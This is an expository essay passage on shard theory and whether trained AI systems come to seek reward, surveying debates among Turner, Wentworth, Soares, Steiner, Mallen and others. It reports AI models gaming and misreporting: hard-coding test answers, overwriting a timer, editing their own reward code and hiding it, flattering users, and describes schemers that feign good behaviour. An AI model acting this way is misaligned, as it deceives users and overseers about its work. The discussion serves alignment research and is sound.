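Pope seems less convinced than Turner that order matters. In a note added to the AXRP transcript, he writes that deep learning isn't very order-dependent, and cites a finding that networks of different designs learn to classify the same images in a similar order. The two views may be compatible, because the finding suggests that training gives repeatable results when the data stay the same. It doesn't show whether a robot that encounters diamonds before mazes ends up different from one that encounters them afterwards, and Turner's argument depends on that difference.

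Turner himself lists several open questions. The first is whether shard theory is broadly right, which he leaves to experiment. He then asks how trainers can ensure that the diamond concept forms, and then the diamond shard. Both should form while the AI is still weak, so he hopes researchers can check by looking inside the network. He is less sure how the shard would avoid being pushed out by others once the AI can reflect on itself. Another open question is what happens when the AI's understanding of the world changes. For example, a robot that values being near diamonds may discover that it is a program running across a server farm, and it isn't obvious what "near" would mean to it then.

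One reader of *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* asked why Turner couldn't replace "approach diamond" with "satisfy humans" and tell the same story. Turner replied in a footnote that he didn't expect the human version to go well as written, even if the diamond version did. The AI would need a range of values, and "satisfy humans" would probably be a bad choice as its only value about people. He thinks such stories are harder to tell for human values, but still possible.

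Decoys are one way to make it harder for a system to learn the proxy instead of the intended concept. To separate "helps people" from "is approved of," trainers need cases where only one is present, such as the unwelcome truth and the flattery in the previous section. Trainers could also reward help that the user never finds out about, or ask questions they know the answers to and penalise wrong answers that the user believes. After enough of these cases, the user's approval no longer predicts the reward.

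Trainers can use a sapphire to test whether a model values diamonds, because they know it isn't one. To test whether a model values helping people, somebody has to judge whether its answers helped, and a model that aims for that judge's approval will pass every test the judge can set. The judge can make fewer mistakes by waiting to see whether the advice worked or by consulting people who know more. But whenever helping still differs from pleasing the judge, the judge is mistaken about what helped and rewards the wrong answer.

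The diamond story has a version of this problem too. A robot that aimed at "whatever makes the trainers give a reward" would have passed all six scenes in the table. Decoys can't rule that concept out, and Turner relies instead on training the robot before it has formed the concept.

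## The case that motives settle on whatever earns reward

Wentworth, the critic who worried about fake diamonds that look real, accepted most of the steps in Turner's diamond story. But in his comments on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, he named one flaw he considered fatal. The trainers in the story label each scene by deciding whether approaching the object in it earns a reward, and the story seemed to assume that they always label correctly. If they sometimes get it wrong, he argued, the robot's motives will come to match the labels, including the wrong ones.

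### Mistakes with a pattern

Wentworth's first version of the argument was that the AI would learn the labelling process itself. Decoys can't rule out a concept of "whatever the trainers reward," and labelling errors favour it, because it also fits the examples the trainers get wrong. The diamond concept fits better only by chance. So once the AI can represent the labelling process, reward will strengthen this concept more than the diamond concept.

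Turner again argued from timing, saying that a robot so early in training has no such concept. Pope added that people don't discover their own reward circuitry by noticing when they feel rewarded. They have to read about it, and even neuroscientists don't devote their lives to activating it. He thinks learners in general are bad at inferring the distant causes of what they observe and often settle on a wrong one, as when a religion attributes natural disasters to an angry god.

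Wentworth partly accepted this and weakened his claim. He now argued that the AI doesn't need to model the whole labelling process, because human mistakes usually follow simple patterns that it can learn separately. He recalled an early experiment with human feedback in which an AI that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold the gripper in front of it, so that it looked to the raters as if the gripper had grasped the ball. An AI can exploit that mistake with a habit about where to put the gripper, without any concept of a rater.

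Wentworth also disputed that the intended motive is the simple one. The robot may already have a concept of a diamond, but a motive to approach or produce diamonds needs further concepts, such as approaching or producing. He compares a motive to a sentence in the robot's internal language, with concepts as the words. The intended sentence is longer than the single word "diamond," and a sentence that exploits a simple labelling mistake may be just as short as the intended one.

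Turner said he had assumed this all along. The robot has learned how to approach things by imitating people, so reward only has to connect the diamond concept to an existing routine. This is a fair answer about the intended motive, but it applies equally to the rival motive, because "approach what looks like a diamond" can use the same routine and is about as long as "approach diamonds."

Even with perfect labels, Turner's trainers would reward the robot for going near diamonds but never for making them. Wentworth thought the robot might want only to be near lots of diamonds, and might even come to dislike diamonds that are far away. He suggested rewarding it for making more diamonds. Turner agreed that trainers could add this, but expected a robot that wanted to acquire diamonds to want to make them even without that reward. As an example, he said he would like to see Dyson swarms, huge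 arrays of solar collectors around a star, though nobody has ever rewarded him for building one.

### How much a mistake costs

Turner asked what exactly would go wrong if a trainer gave rewards imperfectly, and offered two examples that don't sound disastrous. In the first, the trainer rewards 99 percent of approaches to cut gems but only 90 percent of approaches to uncut ones, so the robot might steer somewhat more strongly towards cut gems. In the second, the trainer is grumpy for the first five minutes and gives 5 percent too few rewards.

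Wentworth answered that both examples involve withholding reward from good behaviour, which usually does little harm. The dangerous mistake is to reward something the trainers don't want. When a fake diamond fools the trainer, the reward strengthens "looks like a diamond" but not "diamond." The AI could easily have the broader concept already, because people use real diamonds and good fakes in much the same jewellery. Trainers can include fakes among the decoys, but only fakes they can recognise. If the two motives later conflict, Wentworth expects the broader one to prevail.

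Turner still didn't think this was dangerous. He expected the robot to earn many other rewards by collecting diamonds in activities such as video games and text adventures. A concept like "would look like a diamond to a naive person" has little to do with those rewards and is more complicated than the concept of a diamond, so he expected it to gain little from the occasional fake. Like his prediction about approval, this argument applies poorly to a chatbot trained mostly on human ratings.

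The two also disagreed about how quickly a small advantage grows. Wentworth expected a shard's weight to rise exponentially with the number of labels it gets right. If each correct label doubled the weight, a shard that correctly predicted ten labeling mistakes its rival missed would end up with about a thousand times the rival's weight. Turner expected mistakes to weaken the diamond shard much more gradually.

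Turner objected to treating reward as a correct answer that the robot is trying to predict. Under the simple update rule described earlier, gains add up, so a concept active in 100 rewarded approaches ends up only a little ahead of one active in 95. Geodesic's toy model behaves more as Wentworth expects, because its motives compete for a fixed share and small advantages compound. Whether motives settle on whatever earns reward therefore depends on how they compete inside a real network, which neither Turner nor Wentworth had measured.

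Turner also pointed out that exponential growth would probably break his story even with perfect labels, since a few shards would come to control almost everything. Wentworth then conceded that the exponential form isn't obvious, but said that his argument doesn't need it. He listed several conditions, any one of which he thought would be enough to produce an agent that cares about the proxy:

- Developers train the agent for a long time on a wide variety of data.
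- Gradient descent is surprisingly efficient and usually finds the best possible fit to the rewards, so shards that fit less well die out.
- The proxy is a more natural concept than the intended one, and the strongest shard takes all when shards compete over a decision.
- Competition between shards is winner-take-all for some other reason, and a shard that captures the proxy always has at least a small advantage.

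The list makes the argument harder to dismiss, because refuting exponential growth is no longer enough to refute the argument. But the list doesn't show that any of the conditions is sufficient. Long and varied training is already common, for instance, and Wentworth doesn't explain why it would eliminate an intended motive that fits nearly all the rewards.

### Whether a mixture is good enough

Turner thought critics were asking trainers to do something much harder than his story requires. If an AI searched every imaginable plan for the one with the highest score, a single plan that scored higher than it deserved could ruin everything, and he thought it hopeless to write a scoring rule with no such errors. In his story, trainers only have to reward well in the situations that actually occur, though he granted that even this might take a lot of skill. This makes the task smaller, but it doesn't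 help with mistakes that trainers make repeatedly in ordinary situations.

Pope expected labelling mistakes to add to the robot's motives without replacing the intended one. The robot would have a large collection of shards, each based on a slightly different interpretation of "diamond." Because people tend to think of diamonds as jewellery, the robot would probably prefer cut and polished stones to a giant slab of pure diamond.

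Wentworth asked why having many shards would help. If each could veto a plan, the intended shard could at least block anything worse than the present, but only if the shards were very intelligent and one matched the trainers' intention exactly. If all were imperfect, many would probably fail in the same circumstances. If they voted, shards with similar mistakes could outvote the rest.

Turner's intuition was that the more interests at a bargaining table, the better the chance that some of them are good. He would also much rather have a guaranteed 10 percent of the reachable universe than a 20 percent chance of all of it, although the gamble is worth twice as much on average. He could therefore accept an AI that spends part of its resources on what people value and the rest on its other interests. Wentworth doubted that values can be left out safely, citing Yudkowsky's argument that removing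 boredom alone from human values would lead to a dystopia.

These positions are compatible in some cases. An AI could set aside a region where people live well and use the rest of the universe for staples. That would satisfy Turner's preference for a guaranteed share, provided the AI correctly understood what living well involves. If its concept of living well left out boredom, giving people a larger share wouldn't help.

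### Near neighbours of the target

Soares published a critique of the diamond story in October 2022. He expected training to produce motives close to the target, such as wanting glittering things or stones cut in a certain style. He thought the robot might want to be near diamonds rather than want diamonds to exist. Turner replied, "Why 'rather than' instead of 'in addition to'?" He argued that a robot that likes both glitter and diamonds can still make plenty of diamonds. But he agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly, and said this was one of the main ways he expected the story to go wrong. He thought fairly simple changes to training would plausibly solve it.

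Soares also saw a conflict between making the robot care about diamonds and making it intelligent. He argued that training focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards them, while rewards for tasks that require real thought would promote other motives, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner agreed that other shards would form, but pointed out that his robot's hard tasks all end at diamonds.

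Soares thinks the extra motives become most dangerous when the AI starts to examine its own values. People care about one another enough that most probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand people one by one, yet some could drop a nuclear bomb. A person who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people, or less about those nearby. People who reflect on their motives may also side with the one that feels weaker. For example, someone who loudly enjoys mocking a rival group may come to side with their faint unease about it.

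Turner answered that an AI mainly motivated by diamonds would foresee which ways of resolving conflicts between its motives lead to fewer diamonds, and reject them. He assumes that the AI has a strong diamond shard by the time it reflects, which Soares doubts. Turner also distinguished between motives that directly oppose each other and motives that only compete for resources. Enjoying a rival group's humiliation directly opposes kindness, so reflection may remove one of the two. Making diamonds and making staples compete only for energy and materials, which an AI can divide between them.

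This distinction makes the mixture of motives look less stable in a chatbot, which can't divide its answer between winning approval and benefiting the user when it has an unwelcome truth to tell. On Turner's account, one motive may eliminate the other in this kind of conflict, and nothing in the account guarantees that the motive to benefit the user will survive.

### If early motives get no protection

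*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. When it is high, small changes early in training can greatly affect how the final model behaves in new situations. Turner's story requires substantial path dependence, because the diamond shard is supposed to gain control early and keep it.

A critic can always describe some behaviour that would exploit labelling mistakes and earn more reward. The commenter who doubted that order matters much in very large networks took Turner's main defence to be that training follows a different route and never arrives at that behaviour. But the commenter couldn't see why a single step of gradient descent would favour established shards, since it strengthens every input that would have contributed to the desired result.

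The commenter thinks very large networks work well on new cases because they approximate ideal Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian reasoner considers many hypotheses at once and multiplies the odds between them according to how well each predicted what happened. Suppose "they reward diamonds" starts a million times more probable than "they reward things that look like diamonds," and each reward for a convincing fake is 20 times more probable under the second hypothesis. Five such rewards shift the odds by a factor of 3.2 million, which puts the second hypothesis ahead. The order of the rewards doesn't matter, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. If networks learned motives this way, an early diamond shard would start with an advantage, but enough later rewards for fakes could overcome it.

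The commenter also raised another possibility, which would help Turner's case. Successful parts of the network might take over pieces of the unsuccessful parts early on, leaving the unsuccessful parts less and less room to recover. The commenter was very uncertain which picture is right.

Turner replied that reinforcement learning doesn't intelligently look for behaviour that earns more and more reward. The robot learns only from rewards for things it tries, and what it tries depends on the motives it already has. This is a good reply even if the network updates like a Bayesian, because a robot that never approaches fakes never gets the misleading rewards. The reply is less reassuring about mistakes made during ordinary good behaviour. A chatbot trying to help will often give answers that sound better than they are, and raters will sometimes reward them.

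### Choices the theory leaves open

In *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters*, Charlie Steiner (2023) argues that a plan for training good values contains many choices that nobody yet knows how to make. For example, trainers have to choose a sequence of tasks. If the tasks are all simple, the AI can learn habits that don't refer to people at all. If they become difficult too quickly, it may learn habits that are better than nothing but not what the trainers intended. Steiner asks whether a good range exists between the two, and how anyone would know they had found it.

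The trainers also have to decide what counts as good behaviour. They might reward kindness to individuals or to groups, over a day or over decades, and they need a policy on ethical dilemmas. Different choices will produce different shards. Steiner thinks the trainers need an answer they can trust, though he doesn't think there has to be a single best one.

Timing is an even harder problem, because a capable AI may at some point start protecting its values from further change. If it starts too early, it will preserve simple goals that the trainers didn't want, and if it starts too late, it may already have learned to exploit errors in the reward. Steiner doesn't know how trainers could control the timing, and he doubts that researchers are ready to work on it.

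Turner replied that he had already raised many of these questions, and that ignorance about the choices doesn't show that most of them would turn out badly. Values may form so robustly that the obvious methods work, though nobody can yet be confident of that. One commenter expected almost any set of friendly values to keep an AI from killing everyone, and thought the details could wait. Steiner answered that the plan has to be robust to the particular choices developers will make. If several of those choices can each spoil the result, the chance of getting them all right falls quickly.

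When another commenter asked why difficult tasks would teach the wrong habits, Steiner gave the example of a beginner who learns chess by playing against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and gets a reward for each captured piece. The beginner almost never wins, so they learn to trade pieces in ways that earn quick rewards but don't win games. Capturing pieces is normally useful, and a sensible teacher might praise it, but it is only a means to winning.

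### Rewarding the means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how this kind of mistake can arise even when the people giving feedback make sensible choices. In its opening example, Alice dislikes vegetables but chooses them over ice cream for her health. Her AI assistant could conclude that she enjoys vegetables, treating a means to health as an end in itself.

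They distinguish the reward of a situation, which is how good it is in itself, from its value, which also includes what it is expected to lead to. A common method of learning from human feedback shows people two short clips of behaviour, A and B, and assumes that they choose A with probability

sigmoid(reward in A − reward in B)

People may also consider where each clip is heading. In Marklund and colleagues' model, they choose A with probability

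sigmoid((reward in A + value of A's last state) − (reward in B + value of B's last state))

If people choose between clips by counting rewards they expect to come later, but the method assumes they count only the rewards within each clip, it will credit those later rewards to the clip itself. If the clips show single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons between them link every state, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour.

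Their main example has three states, which I'll call waiting, the means and the end to make their roles clear. Waiting is worth 0 per step, the means is worth −1, and the end is worth a large amount M. The agent waits until it happens to reach the means, where it can either stay or move on to the end. From the end it returns to waiting.

Suppose M is 100 and the wait lasts 98 steps on average. A full round takes 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. Staying at the means earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. But reaching the means is very valuable, because the wait is over and the end is one step away. If waiting has a value of 0, the means has a value of about 97 and the end about 99.

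Now suppose the learned reward is a mixture of the true reward and the value:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The number β is the share of value in the mixture. An agent that maximises the learned reward compares the reward per step from making full rounds with the reward per step from staying at the means.

| β | Learned reward at the means | Learned reward at the end | Per step, making full rounds | Per step, staying at the means |
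|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 100 | 0.99 | −1 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 99.98 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 99.97 | 1.02 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 97.02 | 99.01 | 1.96 | 97.02 |

With 2 percent of value in the mixture, the agent still makes full rounds, but with 3 percent it stays at the means forever and gets the worst possible true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, causes this failure if the end is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

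The example is also relevant to Turner's "in addition to." At 3 percent, the learned reward for the end is still about 50 times the reward for the means, yet the agent never goes there, because it can collect the small reward at every step and the large one only once per round. An agent can therefore have the intended motive at nearly full strength and still not act on it if a weaker motive is much easier to satisfy.

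The proof concerns an agent that maximises its average learned reward, which Turner doesn't expect trained systems to do. A robot that had already learned to continue to the end might keep doing so. But agents sometimes find such loops. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games using reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed at the top indefinitely. It could keep collecting that reward there, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

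Marklund and colleagues caution that their theorem covers only the three-state example, and that real learned rewards probably won't be exact mixtures of reward and value. They expect similar trouble when the end is hard to revisit and a means to it is valuable and easy to revisit but not rewarding in itself. Turner's diamond story includes a reward for a means if the aim is to produce diamonds, because approaching a diamond is at most a step towards making more.

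Feedback can include foresight without causing this problem. One example is a reward studied by Knox and colleagues, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. In the three-state example, staying at the means would then score about −2 and moving on would score 0, so the agent would move on. But Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly in their test environments when the learned scores only approximated this measure.

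Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as repeated handwashing, for a minute at first and then for longer. If the AI learns its reward from experts' choices between therapy transcripts, it may get reward for each short success. Those rewards stop once the patient recovers and leaves, so the AI could earn the most by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. A responsible company would notice and correct this, but the AI might then settle on another step in the treatment, and the company would have to notice that too.

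## When the system already knows what reward is

In the diamond story, Turner's answers to his critics often depended on timing. His robot couldn't aim at reward, or at whatever would fool its trainers, because diamonds already guided it by the time it had a concept of such things. A language model, by contrast, reads about these things before developers give it any reward. Its pretraining text includes explanations of reinforcement learning, research papers about systems that cheated on their tests, and much fiction about scheming machines.

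In late 2025, Turner withdrew his argument that reward-seeking would stay weak because learners form other motives first, in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He still thinks the argument fits people, who come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But he says he didn't understand language models well in 2022 and had been picturing robots. A pretrained model may already be thinking about reward when further training starts, so that training can strengthen those thoughts.

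This changes one number in the update rule, the concept's activity. That number was zero for the baby's sugar circuit, but a chatbot's concept of scoring well can be active from the first rewarded answer. It may also be inactive, since a model that knows what reward is doesn't have to think about it while explaining how to make soup. Turner's revision therefore shows that training could strengthen reward-seeking early, but not that it usually will.

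He has two further reasons for thinking reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. The first is that models may learn from their training data that smart AIs always try to get reward, later conclude that they are smart AIs, and behave accordingly. He calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. The second is that models have turned out to be easier to steer than he expected, so developers could also steer them towards reward, simply by telling them to prioritise it. He suggests developers could make the motive last by telling a model to complete tasks for the sake of reward, then training it on the resulting answers with that instruction removed.

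He still holds that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes reward the learner's goal, and that a reward function is a tool for changing a network rather than a statement of what is good. He also still predicts that ordinary training won't, by itself, make a model mainly seek reward.

### Cheating on the task

By 2025 that prediction looked wrong to many people, because chatbots were regularly cheating on programming tasks. Researchers call this reward hacking, and readers asked Turner whether it proved that reward was the target. He almost agreed and drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed, but then concluded that "reward hacking" covers two different behaviours and that his 2022 essay was about only one.

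Suppose a model has to write a function that passes a set of tests. It could write the expected answers directly into the program without solving the problem. This is specification gaming, because the model earns its reward in an unintended way. It could also find the code that computes its reward and make that code always return the largest number the computer can store, which would be evidence of reward-seeking. Turner says Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut more corners than any other released model he had used, but he classifies almost everything people have observed as specification gaming.

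One commenter found the boundary less clear, citing a case in which a model, asked to make a function run faster, overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. Another replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, as a camera would be, not part of the function itself. By that standard the model gamed the specification, although the second commenter agreed that there are probably edge cases.

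Another commenter thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 do seek reward in a weak sense. They seem to want to "solve the task," and will do strange things that training never specifically rewarded if those things fit their idea of solving it. That idea can include tampering with the tests, so it is closer to what earns reward than to what the user wanted. The commenter didn't expect o3 to overwrite its own reward, and thought this motive mainly affected certain kinds of programming work. In shard theory's terms, this motive would be one shard among several, tied to a concept closely related to reward.

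Turner's essay on reward holds up better under this distinction than his diamond story does. A robot that collects convincing fake diamonds is gaming the specification, and Turner now says Wentworth's complaint was that the story gave no reason why the AI wouldn't do this. A person who receives flattery instead of advice is just as badly off whether the chatbot was aiming at approval or at the reward signal.

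But what developers should do depends on the model's motive. They need to secure the computer that calculates the reward signal if the model cares about the signal itself, and write better tests if it cares about passing them. Some commenters doubted that the difference matters after training, when there is no signal left to seize. Others pointed out that future systems may keep learning while people use them.

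### Eight cases or forty-five

Turner thinks researchers have no reliable way to test why a model acted as it did. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" in its reasoning may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be repeating how AIs talk in its training text, or it may want the reward as a means to something else. It would have to want reward for its own sake to be the kind of system his 2022 essay argued against expecting.

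The experiment he relies on tests tampering, which is easier to observe. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward by progressively worse behaviour, from telling users what suited their politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code for its own reward, which it had never been able to do in training.

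Turner reports that the model tampered in just 8 of 33,000 trials. Anthropic counted 45 of 32,768, or about one in 730. The model also hid what it had done in seven of those 45 trials, a count close to Turner's. A comparison model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials.

The corrected figure still fits Turner's claim that reward wasn't the model's main motive. A system that mainly wanted reward and understood the code should have edited it far more often than once in 730 attempts. But the comparison model suggests that rewarding milder cheating did, very occasionally, lead to editing the reward function itself. A model might also leave the code alone because it doesn't notice the opportunity or has learned that editing such code is wrong. If behaviour can't show why a model cheats, it can't fully show why a model holds back either. Turner nevertheless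 concludes that language models "are not trying to literally maximize their reward signals," which seems firmer than his own doubts about testing allow.

He has made two predictions that could prove him wrong. The first is that nobody will publish a credible result in which a system trained with reinforcement learning meets all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice between more reward with the task undone and a finished task with no more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70 percent of the time, across varied tasks.
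- This comes from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns the reward.

The 70 percent is how often the system must choose reward, not how confident Turner is. His second prediction is about where such a motive would come from. It would fail if the first prediction failed and researchers also showed that the model wasn't just imitating bad AIs it had read about. They could do this by repeating the result in a model that had never read about AI, by showing that the result persists after they remove the stereotype of bad AIs, or by giving a credible analysis that traces the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

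These are useful tests of reward-seeking, but they don't cover many of the problems with proxies. A model could cheat on every programming task, or flatter every user, without refuting either prediction. The last condition is also hard to apply to chatbots, because when people assign the reward, an answer that misleads a rater both does the task in an unintended way and deceives the process that assigns the reward.

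### A learner that tracks reward

Some critics go further and say that reward already is the target. One forum commenter claims this of both humans and language models, and says it is why Claude cheats. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in more detail that a training rule with no goals can produce a system that pursues reward.

Gwern's example is a choice between two levers, one of which gives a reward. Suppose the left lever gives the reward, and a simple network with no memory learns to choose it through REINFORCE, the rule described earlier. If the experimenter then stops training and swaps the levers, the network will keep choosing left forever, because it has learned a habit that used to lead to reward.

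Now suppose the network has a memory and sees its recent rewards, and the experimenter swaps the levers from time to time during training. After training ends, the experimenter swaps them again. The network chooses the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets nothing, and changes to the other one, all without any change to its weights. It has learned to work out from its rewards which lever gives a reward and to choose that one, although the rule that trained it cannot do this.

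This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the training rule alone that a trained system can't pursue reward, but it doesn't settle whether language models do. The network with a memory received its rewards as an input and had to use them to succeed, whereas a chatbot usually doesn't see its score while writing. A coding model comes closer, since it often sees whether its tests passed. Pulling the rewarded lever was also the whole task, so we can't use the example to distinguish wanting reward from wanting to do the task well. Gwern accepts that the outcome depends on the details of the system and its training, and that some learners which plan ahead may not end up pursuing reward.

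### Several motives with the same behaviour

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ask which motives would survive training, leaving aside what the training rule does inside the network. Mallen restates the model in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. He starts with a "cognitive pattern," meaning anything inside the AI that affects its choices, and traces the consequences of the actions it leads to. Some actions earn reward, reward strengthens the pattern behind them, and a strengthened pattern has more influence on the AI that developers eventually release. The model ranks motives by how much the behaviour they cause in training contributes to that later influence.

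Three kinds of motive come out at the top:

- Fitness-seekers want the influence itself, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something else in the long run, such as power, and behave well in training because influence will help them get it.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower motives that happen to earn reward on the training tasks, such as writing in the expected answers or saying flattering things to users.

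At their best, all of these motives lead a model to do whatever training rewards most, including cheating if a task rewards it. They therefore rank about equally, and training that responds only to behaviour can't select between them. The intended motive ranks slightly lower, because a model that wants to help will turn down some of the rewards for cheating.

Reward isn't the only goal of its kind either. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen points out that reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its return:

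G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. A model might care about the return on its current action, or about the reward for the whole task. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, the two are equal at every step, so we can't tell from training which one the model cares about. A model might also want to be deployed, and might give up reward to achieve that.

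Mallen proposes "honest tests" to reveal some of these differences. Developers would give the AI full control over its own training in an isolated container and tell it truthfully what they were doing. The table shows what each motive would lead to if the AI believed them.

| What the AI wants | When cheating pays in training | When given control of its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current task | Cheats | Sets its reward to the maximum |
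| To be deployed | Cheats | Behaves well, so as to be deployed |
| Long-term power | Cheats | Behaves well, so as to be deployed |
| A bundle of narrower things | Cheats | Hard to predict |
| To help the user | Often refuses | Has no reason to raise its reward |

(Mallen's argument covers the motives in the first three rows. The other two rows are extrapolated from the nature of those motives.) An honest test could therefore expose a simple reward-seeker, but passing it wouldn't show that a model wants to help. If developers trained against failures on the test, they might also select for a motive that passes.

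Since behaviour in training doesn't determine which motive a system ends up with, Mallen says that other properties must, and calls these "implicit priors." A single goal such as reward might have an advantage because every task strengthens it. A schemer also has such a goal, but it needs some reasoning to check whether behaving well still serves its long-term aim. If that reasoning never changes what the schemer does in training, it may gradually weaken. One commenter doubted that having a single goal greatly reduces what a network must learn. "I should do well on this test" is a very small part of knowing how to do well, so a network with that goal would still have to learn almost everything that a network with many habits has to learn.

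Shard theory is largely about these implicit priors, such as which concepts are active when reward arrives. The behavioral selection model shows why these details matter but doesn't specify them. Mallen also says the model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives, and that this could be the most important influence.

### The same advantage for good conduct

A model that learns about reward in pretraining also learns about honesty, kindness, and what people complain about in bad advice. If concepts from pretraining are easy to strengthen, these should be too.

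Wentworth had made a version of this argument two years before he criticised the diamond story. *Alignment By Default* (2020) begins with the difference between containing information and having a usable concept. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains everything there is to know about the trees, but nothing in it stands for "tree," so it would be very hard to point to the trees and tell a machine to protect them. In neural networks, however, researchers have found single neurons, or simple patterns across a few neurons, that respond to trees. Wentworth thinks this is because a concept like "tree" summarises the information about a mass of atoms that is relevant far away, which makes it useful for prediction.

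He gave about a 70 percent chance that networks trained to predict would represent human values in a similarly simple way. He later said he had mainly meant the things people care about, and raised that estimate to at least 85 percent. He was less sure that "human values" is a natural concept.

Next, trainers give the network feedback about what people want. The feedback is only a proxy for human values, but a network that already has a simple concept of those values can score well by using that concept. Wentworth describes this as using a model of human values "as a proxy for our proxy." This reverses the diamond problem, since the intended concept is now the shortcut and feedback is the complicated process it stands in for.

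The feedback has to be good enough to show that the concept of human values fits, yet noisy enough that the network can't learn that a model of the feedback process would fit better. Wentworth warns that there may be no feedback that meets both conditions. A rough calculation shows why, if we treat the network as the kind of Bayesian reasoner described in the previous section. Suppose pretraining gives the intended concept a thousand-to-one advantage, and each rewarded mistake that fits the feedback model better than the intended concept cuts that advantage in half. Ten such mistakes would erase it. That would take about a thousand rewards if one in a hundred is such a mistake, and about a hundred thousand if one in ten thousand is.

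Even if the network did have the concept, Wentworth gave only a 10 to 20 percent chance that this route would work. Multiplying by the 70 percent gives 7 to 14 percent, and his overall estimate was about 10 percent. He most expected it to fail because people would try various training methods and keep the systems that seemed to do what they wanted. This selects for systems that look good, even if nobody intends it and the systems aren't trying to deceive anyone.

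Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are far more optimistic, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they argue that it will be easy to give an AI human values, partly because it will learn an ethical code very early in training. They also stress that developers have a lot of control, since developers can choose everything the AI sees and adjust its internal numbers directly.

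Their critics mostly accept that an AI will learn what people value. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* predicts that an AI will easily work out what people wanted, but will care about things that match it only during training. Similarly, the inventors of birth control knew what leads to having descendants but cared about other things. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* makes the related point that training produces systems whose answers get a thumbs-up from raters, who might not approve of the systems themselves.

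Sam Marks, an AI researcher, described the problem in a comment under Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Suppose a model learned in pretraining that raters have a thumbs-up button, and during later training the raters pressed it exactly when they were happy. Marks thought it wasn't obvious whether the model would come to value the button press or the rater's happiness, because both are about equally simple for a model that knows enough about the world. If raters sometimes reward answers that only look good, the rewards favour valuing the button press, and it no longer helps that human values are easy to learn. Trainers could stop before the model learns to exploit these errors, but Marks wanted to see an argument that the model's good motives would be sturdy enough by then.

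Belrose's reply under the same post mostly argues that developers have control over a model, since they can run many experiments on it, cut its reasoning short or return it to an earlier state. This would help them correct a bad motive they had noticed. It would help less in Marks's example, where the two motives produce the same behaviour until the button and the person's happiness no longer go together.

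### Changing what the model reads

If models pick up both good and bad examples from their reading, developers might change the balance of those examples before giving any reward. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested this by training language models from scratch on about 550 billion word fragments each. The models had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards.

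The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary text with about 1 percent invented documents added, including news stories, research papers and science fiction. One set of these documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other showed them behaving well and explained why.

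The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the scenarios from articles and textbooks about AI safety. The invented documents covered situations like those in the article scenarios, but the researchers wrote none for the textbook scenarios. This is how often each model chose the bad option:

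| What the model read | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column is more informative. Each article scenario had thousands of invented documents, so a large effect there could mean that the model had learned specific answers. The good examples helped just as much on scenarios without matching documents, but the bad examples had no effect on them.

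The filtered-text result fits Turner's idea of self-fulfilling misalignment, since models trained on less text about AI made bad choices less often. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so we can't tell from this result whether the negative stories were responsible.

The experiment also complicates the separate roles that shard theory gives to prediction and reward. These models hadn't received any reward, yet they already tended to choose one way or the other when asked to continue as an AI assistant. They had learned through prediction what an AI would do, and they acted accordingly. Whether or not this tendency counts as a motive, it affects which behaviour later rewards can strengthen.

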